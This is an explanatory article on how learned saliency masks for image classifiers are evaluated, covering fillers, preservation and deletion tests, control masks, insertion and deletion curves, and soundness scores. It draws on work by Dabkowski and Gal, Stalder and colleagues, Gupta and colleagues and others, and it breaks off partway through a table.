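# Evaluating learned saliency masks: do they show the regions an image classifier relies on?

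## What a learned saliency mask claims about a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "train" or "seal". Most are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the scores match the labels on example pictures, but nobody can tell from those numbers which part of a picture produced a given score. A saliency mask is meant to show this. It has the same height and width as the picture and holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 marks the pixel as evidence for the class in question, and 0 marks it as dispensable. A learned mask is produced by an optimisation that hides parts of pictures and tracks how the classifier's score changes.

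People want such masks because a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) explain that if "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow, a classifier can label every bear correctly by detecting snow alone. A mask for "polar bear" that covered the snow would reveal this.

Many other saliency methods use gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) points out that this sensitivity differs from sufficiency, because a small change to a pixel can change the score a lot even though the same information is elsewhere in the image. Masking methods make a much larger change by removing whole regions and running the classifier on what remains.

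### The masked image and its filler

A classifier needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so something has to stand where the missing region was. The usual recipe mixes two images:

masked image = x·m + A·(1 − m)

Here x is the original image, m is the mask, and A is the filler, a second image that replaces the hidden parts. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. As an example, we can try four fillers on one pixel with a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The filler values other than black are invented.

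| Filler | Filler value | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Blurred copy of the picture | 160 | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Random noise | 30 | 200 | 115 | 30 |
| Inpainting (new content generated to fit the surroundings) | 90 | 200 | 145 | 90 |

The classifier receives the original pixel when m = 1 and the filler when m = 0. When m = 0.5, as in the middle column, it receives an ordinary pixel of a different brightness. A dog at half brightness on a black background is still plainly a dog, so an area with a mask value of 0.5 may carry nearly all the evidence it would carry at 1. A value of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the area matters half as much. A mask that allows values between 0 and 1 is called a soft mask, and one that holds only 0s and 1s is called a binary mask.

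The choice of filler can change the classifier's response. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. (Their blur departs slightly from the formula because the mask value sets the strength of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing a sharp copy with a blurred one.) Dabkowski and Gal observe that every way of removing evidence brings in some new evidence. If the hidden part is painted green, the classifier may respond as if to grass, which raises the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as giraffes. Blur barely changes a seashore or a mountain range, because their shapes are already broad and smooth. Dabkowski and Gal therefore drew the filler at random each time, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that training could not adapt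 the masks to any single filler.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, objected that blur and noise produce images far from anything in the classifier's training data. They used a generative model to fill in plausible content instead. The question then becomes which region would change the decision if it had contained something else plausible.

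In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) took the simplest option, multiplying the picture by the mask and adding nothing, so A is zero everywhere. This leaves an object on a black background, which they warn in their supplement can act as adversarial information because the classifiers never trained on such backgrounds. They also note that a completely black picture gets relatively high scores for all classes.

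The claim that "these pixels are enough" is therefore always conditional on replacing the rest with the filler A. Trędowicz and colleagues, whose filler combines a distorted copy of the picture with a heavily blurred one, attach this condition to their own masks.

### One mask per picture, or a network that predicts masks

Fong and Vedaldi learn a new mask for each picture. They start with a small circular mask in the centre and adjust its values over 300 steps of gradient descent, running the classifier at each step, until hiding a small region lowers the class score. The classifier stays fixed. For the network they mainly used, the mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which they enlarge to the size of the picture.

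Instead of optimising a mask for each picture, Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network, a mask network, on 250,000 pictures to output a mask for any picture and any requested class in a single pass. Once trained, it handles more than a hundred pictures a second and no longer needs access to the classifier. They also argued that optimising a mask for a single picture makes it overfit, because the procedure can settle on a faint pattern that ruins the classifier's score without hiding anything important. In one of their examples, a barely perceptible mask stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. Such patterns are harder to learn for a network that has to work on many thousands of pictures, though Dabkowski and Gal concede that it could in theory still learn them.

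Fong and Vedaldi's procedure runs the classifier on a picture hundreds of times before producing a mask for it. The drawback of a predicted mask is that it is a well-informed guess at what such a search would find. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their mask network might have its own biases.

Both approaches are still current. Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) optimise each mask separately, which takes about 49 seconds per picture in their benchmark. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues train a network that ranks pixels by importance in one pass, optionally followed by a few correction steps through the classifier. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes a lightweight network that generates a binary mask directly.

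Stalder and colleagues also train a mask network, which they call the Explainer, and they call the classifier the Explanandum. They fine-tuned two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on two photo collections (VOC-2007, with 20 classes, and COCO-2014) and then froze the classifiers. For 210 VOC-2007 pictures with VGG-16, the trained mask network took 8 seconds, while Extremal Perturbations, a successor to Fong and Vedaldi's method, took almost six hours. These times exclude training the mask network, which took up to twelve hours.

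The mask network receives a picture and outputs a separate soft mask for every class. Stalder and colleagues merge the masks for the classes in the picture's labels by keeping the highest value at each pixel. The classifier then runs on two edited pictures, the original times the merged mask m and the original times its complement, 1 − m. The mask network is trained so that the classifier still gives the right classes on the first picture and spreads its probabilities as evenly as possible on the second. A mask of 1 everywhere would meet both aims without explaining anything, so another term in the training objective penalises the mask's area. The last term, total variation, keeps the mask smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring values.

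The mask network learns from image-level labels and the classifier's responses, without object outlines. Stalder and colleagues use the true labels, not the classifier's predictions, to decide which masks must preserve the score. They justify this by assuming that the classifier performs very well on its training images. When the classifier is wrong, the mask network is still trained to find what is actually in the image.

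### Two regions under one name

Dabkowski and Gal give two definitions of the region a mask should cover. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. Let f be the classifier's score for the class, x the image, m the mask that marks the region, and A the image that fills in whatever is removed. Finding the sufficient region means looking for a small m that keeps f(x·m + A·(1 − m)) high, and finding the destroying region means looking for a small m that makes f(x·(1 − m) + A·m) low. Fong and Vedaldi call the first search a preservation game and the second a deletion game.

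Dabkowski and Gal show both regions on a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is tiny and contains only part of one seal's face and some whiskers. They remark that even a person would find it hard to recognise, yet the classifier labels it a seal with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals in the picture. Either region could reasonably be described as the one the classifier relies on. The whiskered face is enough for the label but probably not necessary, because the other seals would still be visible if it were covered.

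More generally, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) states formally that a set of features can be sufficient without being necessary whenever important features also lie outside it. The paper also notes that Dabkowski and Gal sought a single mask that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, but did not explore how it might differ from a mask chosen for only one of them. Stalder and colleagues' objective also combines the two. It favours masks that preserve the score inside and leave no evidence outside, while its area penalty favours smaller masks.

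There may be no single smallest sufficient region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looks for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. One picture often has several such sets, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) builds on this finding. A mask that shows one set may be correct and still leave out others that would work equally well.

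How much of an image a mask must keep also depends on what counts as sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, searched for sufficient pixel sets on three classifiers and three image datasets, replacing the other pixels with black. On average, keeping the original class ranked first took about 4% of the image. Sets that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence took about 53%. In one picture of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

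In their ladybug example, a small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to give the label "ladybug", and so was the whole image, but adding at most twenty more pixels to the small set changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Showing more of an image therefore doesn't always add evidence for a label, so rounding off a soft mask or shifting its edge slightly could change the classifier's answer.

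### Three claims in one mask

Someone who sees a crisp mask that fits closely around a dog will probably conclude that the classifier relies on the region the mask marks, that the mask is binary (every pixel is either in or out), and that its edge follows the edge of the dog.

Stalder and colleagues make the last two claims in consecutive sentences at the start of their experiments. They write that their masks are continuous but have a sharp transition from background to foreground that makes them "effectively binary", and that the masks "adhere tightly to region boundaries". They add that common objective metrics may fail to convey this, so they briefly compare their masks visually with those of five other methods on the same photographs. "This" could refer to both claims or only to the tight fit, and "region" could mean the object or the part of the picture that the classifier uses.

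A mask that outlines the object perfectly is not evidence that the classifier relies on the object. A segmentation program with no access to the classifier could outline a polar bear perfectly even if the classifier relied on the snow around it. Different classifiers can also use different parts of the same picture. When Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks for two classifiers with different designs, the intersection over union (IoU, the area the masks share divided by the total area they cover) averaged below 0.15. With so little overlap, at most one of the two masks can match the object's outline.

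A mask can also show what a classifier relies on without fitting the object well. Fong and Vedaldi found that their mask for "chocolate sauce" picked out a spoon, and hiding the spoon by hand lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce did. Stalder and colleagues' mask for a train includes the tracks, which they attribute to training pictures in which trains and tracks appear together. If they are right, trimming the mask to the train would make it fit the object better but show less accurately what the classifier relies on.

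A binary mask need not follow an object's outline, since a plain rectangle of 1s is also binary. A mask can also follow the outline sharply without being binary. Suppose a mask jumps from 0 to 0.6 exactly at the dog's outline and stays at 0.6 inside it. On a black filler, this mask dims a pixel of brightness 200 to 120. Thresholding the mask at 0.5 (setting every value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0) would restore the pixel to 200, and the classifier might respond differently to the brighter dog. A sharp edge is therefore not enough to call a soft mask effectively binary. Thresholding must also change neither the region shown nor the classifier's response by much.

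Each claim therefore needs its own comparison. Testing reliance takes two kinds of edited picture, as the seal example shows. A preservation test keeps only the region the mask selects and checks whether the class score holds up, while a deletion test hides that region and checks whether the score falls. To test the binary claim, one compares the soft mask with its thresholded version, in both the mask values and the classifier's scores. Boundary adherence, or how closely the mask's edge follows an edge in the picture, can be measured without the classifier, but one has to decide which edge counts. If the classifier detects snow, the right edge may not be the bear's outline.

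## Testing reliance by showing and hiding the masked region

To find out whether a classifier relies on the region a mask marks, evaluators run the preservation and deletion tests and compare both scores with the score for the original image. They then repeat the tests with control masks of equal area that are not expected to mark the evidence.

Each pair of outcomes has its own reading.

| Score with only the region shown | Score with the region hidden | Reading |
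|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The region holds enough evidence, and little remains outside it |
| High | High | The region holds enough evidence, but so does the rest of the picture |
| Low | High | The region holds little of the evidence |
| Low | Low | The classifier needs the region together with its surroundings, or the editing itself confuses it |

A high score in both tests doesn't always count against a mask. A mask of the seal's whiskered face would probably produce this result. The result shows a fault only if someone has claimed that the rest of the picture holds no evidence, which the training objective of Stalder and colleagues aims to achieve.

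A low score in both tests is harder to interpret, but control masks help. If hiding a control region of the same size also makes the score collapse, the editing probably caused the drop. If the score stays high without the control region, the location of the marked region matters.

### Choosing the control masks

The simplest control is a random scatter of pixels with the same total area, but almost any mask will score better in a preservation test, because scattered pixels destroy every shape in the picture. A shifted copy of the mask is a fairer control because it has the same shape and smooth edge. A mask borrowed from another picture also keeps the usual position of masks, which matters because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Borrowed masks rarely have the right area, so one has to pick a mask of similar size or adjust the threshold. Shifted and borrowed masks can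 both partly cover the object, so each picture needs more than one control.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of control matters. It compares several saliency methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, with two control maps that ignore both the picture and the classifier, one made of random values and the other a smooth blob in the centre. The score is higher when revealing a map's top-ranked pixels restores the class quickly. The random map scored 0.45 and the blob 0.74. The blob tied with the method that Gupta and colleagues had designed and beat the mask network of Dabkowski and Gal, which scored 0.66. With only the random map as a control, all the methods would have appeared to be finding evidence.

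Gupta and colleagues attribute the blob's score to the centring of objects, and they repeated the comparison on crops from the corners of the original pictures. The blob's score fell to 0.62, but their own method's score fell to 0.64, so the gap hardly widened and centring can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that a blob reveals one connected piece of the picture, which a classifier can use more effectively than scattered pixels. Comparing the mask with a shifted copy of itself would control for this.

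### Right masks and wrong masks

Stalder and colleagues ran a preservation test with a different kind of control. They collected the VOC-2007 test pictures containing each of five classes (bottle, car, cat, dog and person) and applied all five class masks separately to every picture. A cat picture, for instance, appeared once under its cat mask and once under its dog mask. They thresholded each mask at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, ran VGG-16 on each result, and averaged the probability of the class that was actually in the picture.

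They did the same with three other methods. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a layer inside the classifier and the gradients that reach it. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018), covers the picture with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high. The third was an adaptation of Dabkowski and Gal's method. Stalder and colleagues trained their own network with the same objective because they could not train the original mask network on pictures with several labels.

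The table gives average probabilities in per cent for four of the classes. "Wrong" means the highest score under any of the four masks for other classes.

| Pictures of | Untouched | Stalder: right | Stalder: wrong | Grad-CAM: right | Grad-CAM: wrong | Adapted Dabkowski–Gal: right | Adapted Dabkowski–Gal: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 20.57 | 15.29 | 4.91 | 16.10 | 5.24 | 18.92 | 17.24 |
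| Car | 70.52 | 62.92 | 7.11 | 50.19 | 8.92 | 67.02 | 54.31 |
| Cat | 72.78 | 60.55 | 6.33 | 43.74 | 8.99 | 72.62 | 59.21 |
| Dog | 58.00 | 57.60 | 5.93 | 41.88 | 8.23 | 61.22 | 58.76 |

Judged only by masks for the correct class, the adapted Dabkowski–Gal method would score best in every row. Its cat masks barely change the cat score, which goes from 72.78 to 72.62. But its dog masks still leave a cat score of 59.21 on the same pictures, so most of this success comes from masks large enough to include the cat whatever class they are for. Stalder and colleagues' cat masks lower the cat score more, but their masks for the wrong class reduce it to about 6%, close to the 5% that each of the 20 classes would get if VGG-16 scored them all equally.

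This is good evidence that the masks are specific to a class, but weaker evidence about location, because the wrong masks don't match the correct ones in area. Training penalises the area of masks for classes absent from the picture, so the dog mask for a picture without a dog ought to be nearly empty. The classifier then receives an almost black picture, and its cat score would collapse wherever the cat was. Showing that the classifier relies on the marked place would require moving the cat mask to another part of the same picture, which Stalder and colleagues didn't try.

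The comparison with the untouched picture also needs some care, because Stalder and colleagues used softmax probabilities, which must add up to 100% over all classes. If a picture contains a dog and a person, hiding the person can raise the dog's probability even if the mask adds nothing to the evidence for the dog. This may be why the score for "person" rises from 69.37 to 71.01 under Stalder and colleagues' own person mask. The bottle row has a different problem. VGG-16 gives bottles only 20.57% on the untouched pictures, so the right mask has little to preserve.

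Averaging also hides how much the scores vary across thresholds and pictures. A score of 57.60 for dogs could mean that the classifier gave about 57.60 at all nine thresholds, or that it gave 80 at six of them and 12.8 at the other three. In the second case, the mask would work at some thresholds and fail at others, so the choice of threshold would matter a great deal. Similarly, half the dogs could keep their full score while the other half lost most of theirs. The results include neither the spread of the scores nor the area of the masks at each threshold.

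Stalder and colleagues also tested how well the classifiers label whole test sets of masked pictures. They report the F-score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. On VOC-2007, the F-score fell from 74.2 on unmasked pictures to 72.8 on masked ones for VGG-16, and from 78.2 to 73.2 for ResNet-50. On COCO-2014, it fell from 56.1 to 53.8 for VGG-16 but rose from 56.6 to 57.3 for ResNet-50. The researchers used slightly different cut-offs for masked and unmasked pictures because masking lowers the classifier's raw outputs.

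Stalder and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The black background may disturb the classifier, or the classifier may miss background cues it learned to use, such as the green and blue around cows. Only the second explanation would mean that the mask leaves out something the classifier relies on. A preservation test can't separate the two, but a deletion test could help, because if background cues matter, some of the score should remain after the object is removed. Stalder and colleagues report no deletion test on unseen pictures.

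### One number for area and confidence

A preservation score means little without the area of the mask, so Dabkowski and Gal combined the two in what they call the saliency metric:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the area as a share of the picture, p is the probability of the class, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score from becoming extreme when the area is tiny.

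In the original version, Dabkowski and Gal crop the image to the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, stretch the crop to the classifier's input size, and use the rectangle's area as a. The classifier receives only the crop, not the mask. This method needs no filler and avoids the faint patterns that can fool a classifier. However, the rectangle can be much larger than the region. For example, two small dogs in opposite corners produce a rectangle that covers nearly the whole picture.

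On ImageNet pictures with the GoogLeNet classifier, the network's masks scored 0.318. Hand-drawn boxes around the objects scored 0.284, a centred box covering half the picture 0.645, and the whole picture 1.366. Halving the area lowers the score by 0.69, which accounts for nearly all of the centred box's advantage over the whole picture. The remaining 0.03 reflects a slight gain in the classifier's confidence.

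Stalder and colleagues changed the metric to use the mask itself. They multiply the picture by the mask, take the average mask value as a, and add up the probabilities of all the classes in the picture's labels to get p. This version no longer penalizes a mask for the empty corners of a rectangle. But it brings back the black filler, lets the mask's outline carry information about the class, and treats a mask of 0.5 everywhere as if it covered half the picture.

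Both versions trade area against confidence at a fixed rate. Apart from the floor, the score depends only on the ratio a/p, so halving both the area and the classifier's confidence leaves the score unchanged. A region that covers 0.2 of the picture and keeps a probability of 0.9 scores log(0.2) − log(0.9), or about −1.50. A region that covers 0.05 and keeps a probability of only 0.4 scores log(0.05) − log(0.4), or about −2.08. The smaller region's score is better because it is lower, although the classifier now gives the class less than an even chance. A region of 0.05 would score better than the larger one with any probability above 0.225.

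Besides the methods already mentioned, Stalder and colleagues tested Extremal Perturbations and iGOS++, which also optimises a mask for each picture. They scored an all-zero mask, an all-one mask, and the true outlines of the objects as well.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | −0.85 | −0.67 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| All one | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
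| True object outlines | −0.98 | −1.13 | −0.38 | −0.88 |
| iGOS++ | −1.88 | −1.92 | −1.12 | −1.19 |
| Grad-CAM | −1.41 | −1.29 | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Stalder and colleagues | −1.32 | −1.33 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| RISE | −0.82 | −1.02 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Extremal Perturbations | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Adapted Dabkowski–Gal | −0.31 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

For VGG-16 on VOC-2007, the all-zero mask, which shows the classifier only black, beats three of the six methods. Its area term is at its minimum, log(0.05), or about −3.00, so the confidence term must average about 2.15. That corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.12 for the labelled classes on a black picture, which is enough for a respectable score. In the other three columns the all-zero mask beats at most one method, so the problem depends on how each classifier responds to black.

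Several methods also score better on this metric than the true outlines of the objects do. Stalder and colleagues point out that a very small mask can achieve this, and that the metric puts their own method at a disadvantage because they also want to mark less important regions. Their objection is fair, but it also means that a good saliency score can't support their claims about the shape of the masks. The area and the probability are more informative when reported as two separate numbers.

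### Insertion and deletion curves

The tests so far treat the mask as one region. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that use the whole ranking of pixels. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability of the class.
2. Sort the pixels by their value in the saliency map, highest first.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to a constant value and record the probability again.
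4. Repeat until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

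Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillers for insertion and deletion. They inserted pixels into a blurred canvas because pixels on a plain one create sharp edges, and if those edges happen to form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. Blur is too weak for deletion because a good classifier can often recognize what a small blurred patch contained.

These curves suit maps with many different values. With a binary mask, most of the curve doesn't depend on the mask. Suppose the mask covers 20% of the picture. The pixels inside all have the value 1 and those outside all have the value 0, so the mask doesn't rank the pixels within either group. The two ends of the curve are the untouched picture and the pure filler, whatever the mask. Only the point at 20% tests the mask, and it is the same as the deletion test on the deletion curve and the preservation test with a blurred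 filler on the insertion curve.

The software still has to remove the pixels in some order, and the result can depend heavily on that order. In an invented example, the score starts at 0.9, falls to 0.1 by the time all the marked pixels are gone, and stays there. For the same mask, the area under the deletion curve is about 0.10 if removing the first few marked pixels causes the whole fall, and about 0.26 if removing the last few does.

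Gupta and colleagues found odd horizontal lines and shapes in some of their pictures of retained pixels, and traced them to the default way of breaking ties among pixels with a mask value of 1. Putting the central tied pixels first instead didn't improve the scores of the affected methods.

A soft mask with a sharp edge is only slightly better. Its inner pixels may have values such as 0.997 and 0.993, which a sorting routine can rank. But the ranking may mean very little, because training pushes the values in the region towards 1 and doesn't reward ranking them correctly.

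In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained masks whose values cluster near 0 and 1. They compared these masks on 500 ImageNet pictures with occlusion, an older method that slides a patch over the picture and records the drop in the score. The occlusion maps did better at first, but the masks overtook them once about 20% of the pixels had been inserted. The insertion curve for the masks levelled off at about 50% of the pixels, which matches the average mask value. So the masks seem to separate useful pixels from useless ones better than they rank the useful ones. The areas under the insertion curves were almost equal, at 57.46% for the masks and 57.20% for occlusion, so the areas alone don't show how the curves differ.

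Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, also object that insertion and deletion can give nearly the same scores to a tight map and one that is much too large. Their example is a picture of a digit that the classifier recognises with either map. They add that deletion unfairly penalises a mask that marks only one of several sufficient regions, because the other regions keep the classifier's score high.

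Their alternative, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), moves through the map by value, showing all pixels above 0.98, then all above 0.96, and so on down to a chosen threshold. It rewards accuracy on the pixels shown, subtracts accuracy on the pixels left out, and finally subtracts the share of the picture above the threshold. For a binary mask, ties no longer matter and the formula becomes simple:

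MSI = ½[(S − C) + (S − B)] − area

S is the classifier's accuracy on the region alone, C is its accuracy on everything else, and B is its accuracy when the whole picture is hidden. With S = 1 and C = B = 0.1, a mask that covers 0.2 of the picture scores 0.7 and one that covers 0.5 scores 0.4, so the score now penalizes the oversized mask.

The metric is a weaker basis for comparing explanation methods because Singh and colleagues search for the threshold that gives the highest score and designed their own method to do well on the same metric. On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, their method scores 0.007 and Grad-CAM −0.225, but Grad-CAM does better on the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better, with 0.384 against 0.581. Singh and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that these pictures contain several informative regions. That is plausible, but Grad-CAM may also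 have found more of the evidence. The metric also gives one per cent of the picture's area the same weight as one percentage point of accuracy, and nothing in the metric justifies this.

### When the edited picture looks like nothing the classifier has seen

All of these tests except the crop show the classifier pictures unlike ordinary photographs. If the score falls, the reason may be the missing evidence, or the classifier may be responding badly to an unfamiliar kind of picture. Stalder and colleagues give this reason in their supplement for not printing class scores for masked pictures, yet their table of right and wrong masks consists of such scores.

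Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of filler affects insertion and deletion scores. They scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 fillers, including noise, constant values, shuffled pixels and local averages. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filler, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a filler that suits it.

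The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training data. They measured how far each edited picture was from its nearest neighbour among the training pictures, using the classifier's internal features. Insertion starts from pure filler, so the method that brings back something recognisable first gets the best score. Deletion starts from the real picture, and most of its score comes from the steps before the picture becomes too strange.

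They also prove that the problem doesn't depend on the complexity of neural networks. In a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by the pixel's value times its weight. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output, on average, by an amount that depends only on the weight. Suppose one pixel has value 10 and weight 1, and another has value 2 and weight 3. Replacing the first with zero changes the output by 10, and replacing the second changes it by 6. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second. The two tests rank the pixels in opposite orders, so a saliency method that ranks them correctly according to one test ranks them incorrectly according to the other.

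A more realistic filler doesn't necessarily help. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. When the test removes the snow, an inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The evidence is still in the picture, so a correct saliency map gets a poor score. This is a serious problem for the generative fillers that Chang and colleagues favoured, at least when the classifier relies on the background.

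Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual fillers, those that remove more information also push images further from the training data. Their own filler is an image optimised so that the classifier's last layer receives only zeros, so it differs for each classifier. They report that it balances the two better than the other fillers but does not eliminate the trade-off.

Formby and colleagues trained the classifier on both masked and unmasked pictures, jointly with the network that makes the masks, instead of looking for a perfect filler. They fill the hidden parts with random noise that has the picture's average brightness and spread. Their classifier reached 68.02% accuracy on masked ImageNet pictures and 69.76% on unmasked ones, compared with 70.22% for an ordinary classifier of the same design. The drop in accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, where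 their classifier reached 67.04% on masked pictures and the ordinary classifier reached 75.47%.

A drop in this classifier's score is easier to interpret because it was trained on noise-filled pictures. But it has also learned to work with the masks, so Formby and colleagues' approach can't be used to determine what a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on, such as the frozen classifiers Stalder and colleagues explain.

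With a frozen classifier, one can still check how much the results depend on the filler by repeating both tests with several fillers, including at least one that was not used to train the masks. Running the classifier on the filler alone also helps. Picard and colleagues did this and found that the classifier still confidently predicted a class for most fillers. The control masks should be tested in the same way as the real mask. If, with every filler, the classifier predicts the class when shown the real mask's region but not when shown a shifted mask's region, an unfamiliar background is a poor explanation for the difference.

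### Masks for labels the classifier rejects

A high preservation score doesn't rule out that the same procedure could have found an equally convincing mask for a false label. Gupta and colleagues show that this happens. For one small photograph of a bird, the classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then optimised a mask for "frog", and the probability of "frog" averaged about 0.71 as the top-ranked pixels appeared on a grey canvas.

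They borrow two terms from logic to describe what a method should do. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. A saliency method should likewise be able to justify the labels that the classifier gives and fail to justify the others. Let f be the classifier's probability for a label on the whole picture, and g the area under the insertion curve for the mask made for that label, with grey as the filler. Leaving aside small thresholds that keep tiny probabilities from distorting the result, the two scores are:

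completeness = min(g/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/g, 1)

Completeness falls when the mask supports a label less than the whole picture does, and soundness falls when the mask supports the label more. Gupta and colleagues compute both for every label, keep the lowest value for each picture, and average over pictures.

In one of their examples, the classifier gives a photograph a probability of about 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They made masks with a weak and a strong penalty on total variation. The weakly smoothed masks gave areas of 0.70 for "desk" and 0.29 for "desktop computer". Completeness was perfect, but soundness was only about 0.44 because the "desktop computer" mask more than doubled the support for its label. Stronger smoothing brought the areas to 0.65 and 0.15, which lowered completeness to 0.97 and raised soundness to almost 0.9.

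The same pattern appears on average over 1,000 Imagenette pictures. The standard version of Gupta and colleagues' method uses the strong penalty and upsampling, meaning it learns a coarse mask and enlarges it to the picture's size.

| Version of the method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing and upsampling | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Weaker smoothing | 0.87 | 0.65 |

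Researchers usually defend upsampling and smoothing by saying that they prevent ugly artefacts. Gupta and colleagues agree that the masks look better, and find that completeness drops slightly. Better looks alone don't justify these methods, because the classifier may use what people see as an artefact. The large gain in soundness is a better argument, since smoothing makes it harder to find scattered pixels that support a false label. On CIFAR-10, where they used no upsampling, raising the smoothing penalty from zero to its highest setting lowered completeness from 0.92 to 0.77 and raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57.

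Dropping the upsampling improved the usual scores, raising the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.77 and lowering the saliency metric from −0.90 to −1.18. A researcher who tuned a method on preservation alone would therefore remove its safeguards against false labels.

A method can also get a good soundness score by making one mask for the most likely label and returning it for every other label, because it then never makes a mask to justify a false label. Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier masking method did this, and that their own method's soundness also jumped when they made it do the same. Even their random map scored 0.69 on soundness. A soundness score is therefore only informative alongside good completeness and masks that differ between labels. Binary masks also raise the problem of ties, since g comes from an insertion curve. The definitions allow other measures in place of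 g, and the plain preservation score would be a natural substitute for binary masks.

When Stalder and colleagues tested wrong masks, such as a dog mask on a cat picture, they recorded the score for "cat". Testing soundness would instead mean comparing the score for "dog" on the masked picture with the score for "dog" on the whole one. They had already run the classifier on the masked pictures, so this would have required no further experiment. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to extend soundness to pictures with several correct labels, which are common in VOC-2007.

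## How training gives a continuous mask sharp transitions

Stalder and colleagues describe their masks as effectively binary, although their mask network outputs continuous values. There are far too many possible binary masks to search through them directly. A grid of 7 by 7 patches allows 2^49 masks, or about 563 trillion. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Stalder and colleagues use, the number of possible masks has more than 15,000 digits. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) calls it infeasible to try every combination of pixels. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) describes the same obstacle for subsets of the words in a text.

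Gradient descent avoids this search, but it needs values that can change a little at a time. If a network produces a binary mask by thresholding a continuous one, a tiny change in a continuous value almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to decide whether a pixel should be in or out. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), which introduced the Extremal Perturbations method, first defines a mask in which every pixel is 0 or 1, then allows all values in between so that gradients can be used.

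A continuous mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so something has to push its values towards the two ends. Stalder and colleagues' mask network passes each raw output t through a sigmoid function, e^t/(1 + e^t), which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The sigmoid makes steep edges easy to produce. For example, if the raw outputs climb from −10 to 10 in ten equal steps, only three of the eleven mask values (0.12, 0.50 and 0.88) lie between 0.1 and 0.9. But the sigmoid can just as easily produce a mask of 0.5 everywhere, so the training objective has to favour steep edges.

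### Two forms of total variation

Stalder and colleagues penalise total variation by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. Dabkowski and Gal also penalise total variation, but they square the differences before adding them. The two penalties have different effects at an edge, as a single row of pixels shows.

| Edge from 0 to 1 | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
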